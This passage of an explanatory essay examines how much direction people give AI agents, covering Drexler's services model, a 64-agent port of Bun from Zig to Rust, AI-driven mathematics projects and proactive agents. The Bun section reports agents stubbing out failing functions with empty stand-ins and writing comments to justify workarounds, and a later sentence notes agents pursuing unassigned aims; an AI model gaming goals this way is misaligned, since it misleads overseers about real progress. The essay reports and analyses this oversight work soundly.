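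Critics of the forecast still found the model useful. Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He valued Drexler's work more as a research program than as a prediction, because he thought AI systems built from separate, bounded parts deserved further study. He also credited the model with making people specify which tasks they wanted powerful AI to do. The blogger Scott Alexander was glad to have found the report, but complained in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* that its claims all began to sound the same after a while.

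### What language models changed

Drexler circulated his report in parts between 2016 and 2018, and published it a month before OpenAI introduced GPT-2, an early large language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, still accepts much of the report but criticizes it for neglecting *foundation models*, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each job in the economy.

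In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report. He thought that his general account of how AI is developed and used had held up well, but that the technology had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated. He had pictured specialized systems providing specialized services, but a single language model could translate, summarize, write programs and answer medical questions. Ngo had expected something close to this when he wrote that services with similar abilities would merge.

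Drexler conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that general agents are more complicated than services, though he did not think they had refuted it. The models were also evidence that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed. He still saw no persuasive reason to build powerful ones, but he expected people to do so.

Drexler defended the services model by arguing that people mostly use general models for particular jobs. Developers adapt a model to a task through further training or instructions, which makes it cheaper and more reliable for that task. A general model can therefore provide a bounded service, and Drexler concluded that general ability makes specialization easier. On this account, the services model still describes how people use AI, but one of its safety arguments becomes weaker. Engineers can no longer assume that a translation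 service can only translate, since the same system may also be able to write malicious software.

Drexler also thought that the models of approval he had described now existed, because a language model trained on so much human writing can predict that people would object to a monstrous plan. But the same training allows a model to imitate people who make such plans. He pointed out that a language model with no goals of its own can still play the part of an agent that has them, depending on its instructions. Branwen had drawn a similar lesson from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He had thought the possibility that a tool might contain something like an agent was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate one after being trained only to predict text.

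In 2023, Drexler judged that fast, automated AI research had not yet begun, so his account of human involvement in it remained untested. He expected the main danger to come from people who misuse AI out of malice, ambition or carelessness. He also expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models, until they could do everything people had hoped for from a well-behaved general agent.

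## AI agents that carry out a whole project from one person's goal

Drexler argued that general agents would add little to a collection of bounded services. But by 2026, companies were selling general models as AI agents, which take a goal and choose and carry out many steps toward it. One person could run dozens of them on the same project. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such project in enough detail to show who decided what.

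Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running, testing and packaging JavaScript software. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so he was writing about his employer's product. The agents were copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and for much of the work he used a version the company had not yet released.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a programming language in which programmers decide when to release each piece of memory. A program uses more and more memory if they forget, and may crash if they release a piece too early or twice. Bun's developers had been fixing such mistakes one at a time. Rust, another language, has a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that rejects many of them automatically.

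But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to rewrite it and could improve nothing else during that time. He would never have started a rewrite that took so much work, much as Licklider had avoided problems that required too much clerical work.

Sumner's goal was the same program in Rust, with the same features, design and speed, in code his team could still maintain. He made two large decisions himself. The agents would translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and the Rust would follow the Zig as closely as if a program had converted it line by line. Improvements to the style could wait. After that, he and the agents divided the work like this:

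| Stage | What the agents did | What Sumner did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Wrote a porting guide, and worked out how long each piece of memory had to last | Discussed the guide with Claude for three hours, and read the results |
| Translation | Translated 1,448 files, at up to 1,300 lines a minute | Tried the procedure on three files first, and banned commands with which the agents were undoing one another's work |
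| Compiling | Fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, and decided where to move code whose parts depended on each other in a circle | Noticed a shortcut and had the reviewers reject it |
| Testing | Fixed failures until every test passed | Isolated tests that were crashing the machine, and made sure the agents were not skipping any |
| Adoption | | Tried the program, made it Bun's main version, and put off releasing it |

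At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each change, two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code handed a piece of memory to another component to close later, but then released it immediately. The compiler accepted this, but a reviewer pointed out that the component would keep using the released memory.

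The shortcut appeared when Sumner told the agents to get every part of the program to compile. Some replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which brought the program closer to compiling but further from working, just as Wiener's bottle factory made more bottles but less money. The agents had also begun writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He generally corrected the agents' instructions instead of their code, since one change to the instructions affected all later work.

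The port added about a million lines. Reading them all at ten lines a minute would take about 42 forty-hour weeks. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original, but mainly to check whether the reviewing agents were catching the differences. He therefore approved the port as a whole without approving most of its lines individually.

Sumner gave the agents one goal, but he had to do far more than state it in a sentence. For most of the 11 days, he watched their output for problems. He planned, instructed, monitored and intervened, as Sheridan and Hennessy had said a supervisor would, and this took considerable skill. In a post about Sumner's account, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering" and singled out the trial runs and adversarial reviews.

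The port was finished on May 14, 2026, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. By July, the new version had fixed 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. It had also introduced 19 known bugs in things that had worked before, all of which the team has fixed.

### An existing program as a statement of the goal

The agents could work for so long without asking questions because the old program already contained most of the answers. Someone who requests a new sales report may not have decided when a sale should be counted. In a port, every such decision is already in the old code, so an agent that needs to know what Bun should do with a damaged file can read that code or run it.

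Bun's tests turned many of those answers into criteria a computer could apply. On one version of Linux, the tests checked nearly 1.4 million results. Sumner's team had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. An agent could learn within minutes whether a change had worked, without waiting for a person, an advantage similar to the one AlphaZero had in chess.

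People still gave a great deal of direction, but they gave most of it beforehand. Sumner wrote the first line of Bun in April 2021, and he and his colleagues spent the next five years deciding what it should do. A team building a new product has to make such decisions as it goes.

The regressions were in behavior that the tests didn't cover. One agent left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. In another case, an agent copied a necessary step into a kind of check that Rust keeps in the version developers use for testing but removes from the version they release, so the released program skipped the step.

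An old program can also be an incorrect specification of the goal. The agents copied at least one of Bun's existing mistakes, which came to light when the Rust version stopped with an error. No test measured whether the team could maintain the new code. To keep it maintainable, Sumner made the Rust resemble code his team already understood.

### Who chose the problem in mathematics

Mathematicians can state some goals even more exactly. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. The remaining task was to formalize it, or write out every step in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. A Dutch computer scientist proposed this about twenty years ago, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a community effort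 since 2024.

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also has a group at Columbia University, tested how far Claude could get with Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reported that dozens of agents finished in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof. Peng's mathematical instructions were occasional and brief, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon."

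The agents had failed at first because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he had built with colleagues. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, the platform links all the theorem statements in one structure and divides projects into "missions" that people and agents can take on in parallel. The agents used this structure to decide what to prove next, so a program had taken over part of the supervision that Engelbart called executive capability.

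Lean users can leave a placeholder where a proof should go, much like the empty functions in Bun. But Lean reports any placeholders that remain, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that the finished proof has none.

People gave even less direction in two other projects. In August 2026, Anthropic described how Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 agents. He left the mathematical choices to Claude and mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". The agents did not prove the hypothesis, but they improved a known bound on a related quantity, a result that only someone who knew the field could recognize the value of.

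The other project concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a group of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Thirty switches have about a billion possible settings. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the time any method needs must grow exponentially with the number of switches, and hundreds of later papers assumed this. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this hypothesis. An internal model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with "no human input", and researchers then worked with Claude to present it more clearly. Anthropic does not say who chose the problem, but its importance came from people, who had been building on the hypothesis for 27 years.

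The table compares the four projects. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Project | Who chose it | Human direction during the work | Tokens produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | Sumner | Detailed procedures and repeated corrections | 690 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Peng | Occasional priorities | About 6 billion |
| Riemann hypothesis | Sumner | Mostly encouragement | 31 million |
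| Core of the 3-SAT algorithm | Not named | None | 14 million |

The amount of direction people gave did not depend on how hard the problem was. The 3-SAT result overturned a central assumption of computer science, but any correct algorithm would meet the goal. The port reproduced an existing program, but it also had to be fast and easy for a particular team to maintain. Peng found that large projects also need organization, even when the goal is exact. Four successes that one company chose to publicize cannot establish a rule, but they fit the view that people have to give more direction when a goal leaves more undecided.

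Someone must also make sure that a formal statement expresses the intended question. Nobody has to read the millions of lines that follow from the statement, but if it contains an error, they will prove the wrong thing. For Fermat's theorem, a program compared the agents' statement with the one mathematicians had already put in Lean's main library. For the 3-SAT result, AI models wrote the formal statement and compared it with the paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's notice that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". The company kept the file short so that people could check it, and a volunteer, Totó Busnello, read the formal statement by hand.

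A correct proof may not be what mathematicians most want. Buzzard praised the Fermat project as an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, only about what formalization can now do.

### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Licklider wanted people to form hypotheses and computers to test them. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. If AI mainly helped scientists by testing their hypotheses, these backlogs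 should be shrinking.

A backlog can grow even if testing gets faster. Suppose a laboratory used to form five hypotheses a month and test all five. If AI helps it form ten and test seven, it tests 40 percent more than before, but its backlog grows by three hypotheses a month. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. The scientists were estimating their own time and backlogs, and two of the organizations behind the survey develop AI, so the seven-hour figure warrants more caution than the direction of the change.

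Machines can now form good hypotheses, though it is unclear from the survey whether people or machines formed the extra ones. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. According to Google DeepMind, he described the problem in 2024 to Co-Scientist, one of its AI agents, before his team had published the answer. Within two days the agent proposed five explanations and ranked his team's explanation first. But Penadés had chosen and framed the problem, and he could recognize the right answer only because his team had already done the experiments.

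AI agents do not yet reliably carry out a whole project from one person's goal. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested how well agents explain experimental observations. On one measure, the best agent scored 22.7 points below a reference explanation on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared how well 73 scientists and 25 AI models predicted patterns of racial and gender inequality, explained them and revised their explanations. As its title indicates, each group was stronger in some respects.

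Licklider's division has therefore partly reversed in laboratory science, where a machine may propose an explanation that people then have to test on living bacteria. In mathematics and programming, where tests run on a computer, agents can both propose ideas and test them. When hypotheses are easy to produce, someone also has to decide which ones are worth an experiment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that this selection starts well before the laboratory, because even simulations and further machine reasoning cost money. Agents can rank the candidates, as Co-Scientist did, but how much a laboratory should spend on safe or risky questions depends on what its scientists and funders want to find out.

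### Agents that start work unasked

In each of these projects, a person or company started the agents' work, but other agents start tasks by themselves. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. On December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user has connected.

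Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about the software company Cognition, says that Cognition's programming agent, Devin, can watch a team's messages and start on a problem nobody has assigned it. Silas Alberti of Cognition predicts that within a year or two, 90 percent of agents' working sessions will begin this way, with the agent finding a problem and sending someone the solution. Cognition sells Devin, so it has a commercial interest in this prediction.

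Such an agent still serves a goal a person sets, such as keeping the software running, but it chooses the smaller goals itself. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, deciding whether to do a job at all belongs to level 10. If Devin only proposes a repair and a programmer has to accept it, the repair stays at level 5. The programmer can still reject the repair but no longer decides which problem to work on first.

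Horvitz's LookOut also acted unasked, but a wrong guess usually just opened the calendar at the wrong week. Guessing wrong about a purchase costs more. Suppose an agent could save its user $5 worth of effort by buying something the user wants, but would waste $45 if the user does not want it. If *p* is the probability that the user wants it, buying without asking is better than doing nothing only when

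5*p* > 45(1 − *p*)

which means the agent must be more than 90 percent sure. If a mistaken purchase wasted only $5, it would need to be just over 50 percent sure. An agent with access to someone's email and bank account therefore needs different thresholds for different actions, as Maes's email assistant had in 1993.

Users also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of its programming agent let it run without approving each action in more than 40 percent of sessions, about twice as often as new users did. They also interrupted it more often. They had moved from approving steps in advance to watching the agent work and interrupting when needed. This saves time, but the user has to notice a problem before it does harm. Agents have also pursued aims that nobody gave them, a more serious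 problem that a person may miss by watching only for mistakes in the assigned task.

### What people should keep

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can and should stay in control of advanced AI. They expected a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them. They compared this shift with the Industrial Revolution, when much manual labor gave way to operating and monitoring machines.

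Narayanan and Kapoor gave two main reasons. Saying exactly what one wants is hard, as people find when they hire an outside company to write software. And companies will have a commercial reason to keep control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. They admitted that companies would always be tempted to let AI systems do larger tasks from start to finish, but thought the resulting risks would hold companies back and that regulation should help.

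Sumner's job during the port fits their description well, since he specified and oversaw the work and wrote almost none of the code. But the port also shows that even if people keep this role, far fewer of them may be needed. Three engineers working for a year would have put in about 150 weeks, while Sumner's part took less than two, not counting the later cleanup. Agents also did most of the overseeing, reviewing every change while he mainly checked that their reviews were sound.

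Some people also refuse to hand over work that a machine could do. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analyzed the answers of 3,785 doctoral students to a survey by the journal *Nature*. They found four patterns in how comfortable the students were with AI for different tasks, such as designing experiments, analyzing data or writing an article. They suggested that the students were setting boundaries about delegation, authorship and responsibility. Better software would not by itself remove such objections. The students chose to take part in the survey, so the share who fit each pattern may be different in other groups.

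In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about handing much larger decisions to AI. Axios reported, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, both said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. All three men run competing businesses and had reason to reassure the public.

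Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will, though Axios stood by its report. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and thought AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

Amodei's distinction clarifies his earlier remarks. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions every minute, possibly better than a person would, but the passenger still chooses the destination and the law still decides how safe the car must be. A government, by contrast, has to choose between purposes, such as lower taxes and better hospitals. Wang and Altman's phrase "in charge" is less precise, since it would cover both a manager who approves forty steps and one who types a single sentence.

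The distinction is harder to apply when a machine performs the same task millions of times. A bank that lets an AI system assess loan applications is delegating a task. If most banks used the same system, its judgments about which neighborhoods and occupations are too risky would amount to a national lending policy that no bank had intended and no legislature had approved. A legislature could still overrule that policy, but only after someone had compared the separate decisions and noticed the pattern.
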